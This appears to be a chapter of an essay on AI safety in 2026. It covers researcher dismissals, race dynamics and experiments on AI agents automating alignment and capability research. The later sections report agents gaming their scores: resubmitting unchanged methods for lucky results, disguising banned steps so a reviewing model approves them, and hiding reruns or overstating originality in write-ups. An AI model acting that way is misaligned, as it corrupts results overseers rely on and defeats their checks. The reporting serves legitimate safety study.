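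In early October, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the first accounts, such as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation. Korbak and Balesni were listed first and second on the 2025 appeal on chains of thought.

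OpenAI gave its account on 9 October, after the three researchers had posted a letter to its safety oversight groups about their dismissal. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It added that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but it did not describe what the researchers had shared.

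The researchers gave their account in that letter and in posts on X. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to keep its models open to monitoring, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that OpenAI's handling of the matter had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

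Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers sent and what the rules allowed, and parts of both accounts could be true. A detail about how a model was trained may be what an evaluator needs to explain an incident and also be valuable to a competitor, so an employee who shares it could be doing the job well while breaking a rule. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. That description fits what both sides have said better than calling it a quarrel over whether safety matters.

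In a similar case in 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, for alleged leaking. According to his account, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had written a memo about poor security at the company and shared it with the board after a serious incident. He says the alleged leak contained no private information and that he was told he would have kept his job if not for the memo. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. In June 2024, a group of mostly former OpenAI employees asked AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks without retaliation.

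These conflicts come from the arrangement that Anthropic defended in 2023, in which alignment researchers joined the companies to get access to the best models. The companies also decide what the researchers may say about those models. Evaluators such as METR depend on the companies for both access and permission to speak.

### Whether to keep building

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which is much closer to capability research than to alignment. In September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a public post that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff did understand, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

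Two people staying at Anthropic then publicly agreed with parts of what he said. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Hubinger, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop such a plan. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said more senior employees were more worried, and companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

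Marks's impression is weaker evidence than a survey would be, but it suggests that engineers worry too, not only alignment researchers. By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies, including senior researchers, had signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a similar worry in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that after an experiment in 2023 convinced him that reasoning models would scale, he and a colleague spent the night in the office wondering how to tell people that machines smarter than humans were coming, rather than thinking about products or benchmark scores.

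The same worry has led these people to different decisions. Coxon left, Hubinger stayed to work on alignment, and Pachocki went on to build the models while calling for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Nolan adds, however, that the consequences can be worse when a powerful model does not follow them.

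Financial pressure makes it harder for these companies to stop. Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI, which was founded to be free of investors' demands, was preparing an offering at more than $1 trillion and will soon have to answer to public shareholders. An open letter tried to block OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, but a revised restructuring went ahead that October and removed the cap on investors' returns.

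OpenAI's view of competition has also changed. In its 2018 charter, the company considered a race dangerous enough to justify helping a rival. On 30 November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Elsewhere, OpenAI says it will push for common international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development. In the meantime, it wants the leading laboratories to write voluntary standards together, with or without government support.

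## AI systems that do both kinds of research (2026)

OpenAI's superalignment team had planned to hand most alignment research over to AI. By 2026, AI agents were doing much of the routine work in AI research, and the same agent could do either alignment or capability research.

A developer can give an agent a model, some computing time and a set of tests, and ask for a training method that raises the scores. The agent is doing capability research if the tests are mathematics problems, and alignment research if they measure how often the model lies under pressure. In both cases it reads papers, writes code and runs experiments, and switching it between the two takes little more than new instructions and tests.

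Programming was the first part of the work that researchers handed over to AI systems. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at the leading companies now code entirely through AI systems. OpenAI has said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in work that Claude can handle.

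Companies have reasons to exaggerate such claims, so an outside measurement is useful. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

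Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence because it might help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

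### Ten failures that agents could measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned alignment research to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Kirchner, who works at Anthropic, had earlier worked on the superalignment team's experiment on weak supervisors. The researchers chose ten alignment failures that already had benchmarks and, for each, a small open model to train.

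| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need | Llama-3.2-3B |
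| Deception | Says something under pressure that it privately knows is false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
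| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Then five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would choose a method, write a short paper describing it before seeing any results, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and post the score to a forum that the others could read. They could search the web, use any training method and build their own data, but they could not train the model on the outputs of a stronger or larger model or use any benchmark questions. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read their code and blocked methods that broke these rules.

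The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.70 has closed 25% of the gap to a perfect score of 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

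Chen and colleagues also tested every trained model on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval), the kind of before-and-after comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked for in 2022. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three tests lay entirely below the original model's interval. This rule catches large losses but can miss small ones. For example, on a test of 500 questions, the interval for a model that gets 60% right extends about 4 points either way, so the model could lose 4 points and still pass.

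The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. For each, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri, an audit in which another AI tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, the trained models did better in almost every case. But when agents worked on just one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

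Some gains were modest. On sycophancy, two comparison runs closed 23% and 29% of the gap. Removing the shared forum cut the first run's figure to 17%, and removing the literature survey cut the second's to 21%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two comparison runs differ from each other by about as much as the forum seemed to contribute.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Participants had up to eight hours to write down a method. The team received 30 methods covering seven of the failures, implemented them faithfully and trained each model three times.

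The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the GPUs. The team paid people $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours.

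Chen and colleagues next started 30 runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents may not need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start. They still depended on human research, because they began every run by reading the published literature.

For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which adapts an existing technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO, a simplified form of RLHF. When the researchers made agents submit only ideas that an AI judge considered novel, the winning methods scored as more original than the human ones. In the Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

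Agents assigned to reduce faults such as reward hacking and deception occasionally engaged in both. Monitoring caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods (2.4%), and none of these cases became a reported result. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data to imitate a benchmark's format or disguised a banned step so that the reviewer would approve it.

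In a last experiment, closer to what a company would want, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet could only write training data, and had to reduce all ten failures together. In about 60 hours it found a set of 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet had been optimising for that same audit, which makes the result look better, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

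Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to alignment problems without a benchmark, and that benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves in use. They did not test whether the improvements survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks, under which Baines and colleagues found alignment midtraining to be fragile. Chen and colleagues also checked only three abilities, so their methods might have damaged others.

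### Agents on open-ended research

Tests of capability research have set a higher standard. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). In SDPO, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

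Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and with equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical training and kept the lucky results, as some of the alignment agents had done. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both models also presented their methods as more original than they were, so Epoch AI's staff had to check everything by hand.

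Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method without mentioning its source, but it still fell short of the original. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, did not set a target score. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent running Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 for use of the model. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and scored one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

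The agents did all the engineering without help. They fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own. But they tested these on tiny or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours, and wrote up the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Other AI systems that reviewed the papers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

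One of the study's two questions came from the UK AI Security Institute and concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other asked for a way to detect when new data differ from a model's training data, which is close to one of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Neither question was mainly about making models more capable. The rejections are therefore at least as much a warning about automated alignment research as about automated capability research, although people often cite the study as evidence about the latter.

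Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six newer models all fell below the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks taken from Epoch's work. These results are compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, because a company can go much faster when agents do the engineering and people still choose the questions and recognise dead ends.

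Agents beat people at alignment research and lost to them at capability research, but the experiments differed too much to show that AI is better at alignment research. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with untested human ideas from one working day, on small models that nobody had tuned against these failures. Epoch AI compared its agents with a finished method that had already beaten a strong baseline. A fair test would have to give the same agents the same budget for both kinds of research and compare them with equally good human work.

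### Which results can people check?

The companies' plans depend on agents becoming good at alignment research as well as capability research. OpenAI stated this most clearly in its superalignment plan. Chen and colleagues say they next want agents that can detect and correct subtler failures, and further trials on models like those Anthropic sells. Under these plans, each generation of models would generally help align the next, and people would hand over more of the work each time.

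*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating alignment research could go badly wrong even if the AI agents are not trying to sabotage it. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute and includes Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal for AI debate.

They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Capability research has many fuzzy steps, but it usually ends in a crisp test. The researcher trains the model, runs the benchmark and sees whether the score went up. The equivalent alignment test would put a powerful model where it could do serious harm and see whether it did. Nobody can safely run that test, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or models with deliberate faults, and judge how much these reveal about how a powerful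 model would behave when it could do serious harm.

People may misjudge this without finding out. In most sciences, later experiments reveal such mistakes, but in alignment the later experiment might be the release of a dangerous model.

Bowkis and colleagues think agents would make the mistakes harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They may also produce far more research than anyone can read carefully. Models already overstate their work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

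A company can draw a wrong conclusion from papers that are each correct. Suppose it starts with even odds that its next model is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing an aim of its own. Ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, and the risk is about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, together they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the odds at 2 to 1 and the risk at 33%. Copies of one agent are especially likely to share an assumption because they have the same training and blind spots.

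If this is right, automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research, because agents improve fastest where feedback is quick and reliable. Chen and colleagues share some of this worry. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed only half an hour of training. But harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, in which case alignment might advance more slowly than capability.

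Their study is also the best evidence for the reply that much alignment work has measurable targets. Deception, jailbreaks and power seeking all have benchmarks, and agents improved the scores without obvious damage to general ability. A company could use such agents now. Bowkis and colleagues would not object to much of this, since people chose the benchmarks and interpreted the scores. They are concerned about the later stage, when agents also design the benchmarks and a flaw in one affects all the research that relies on it.

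Some research on supervising stronger models can also be measured. The superalignment team scored its weak-supervisor experiment by the share of the performance gap it recovered between the weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 project in which agents tried to raise this score and reportedly did better than people. The score gives a clear measure of progress on part of scalable oversight, but only because the correct answers were available.

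Supporters of automation hope scalable oversight will handle the remaining work by breaking judgments people can't make into smaller ones they can. Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in this approach. First, some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how far results from a deliberately faulty model apply to a real one. Second, debate and similar methods were designed to combine answers by simple logic, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another. They still consider scalable oversight one of the two best hopes. The other is that agents trained on research people can check will also do well on research people can't check.

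Neither side has tested the case that matters most to it. Chen and colleagues' evidence covers known failures with existing benchmarks, mostly in small models. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument with examples, but did not run an automated alignment programme to see how often undetected errors occur. They suggest two ways to start testing this. One is to take questions that experts can judge and beginners can't, and measure whether an oversight method helps the beginners reach the right answer. The other is to give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. Kirgis and colleagues tried something close to the second with two questions, and the experts easily saw that the agents' work was poor.
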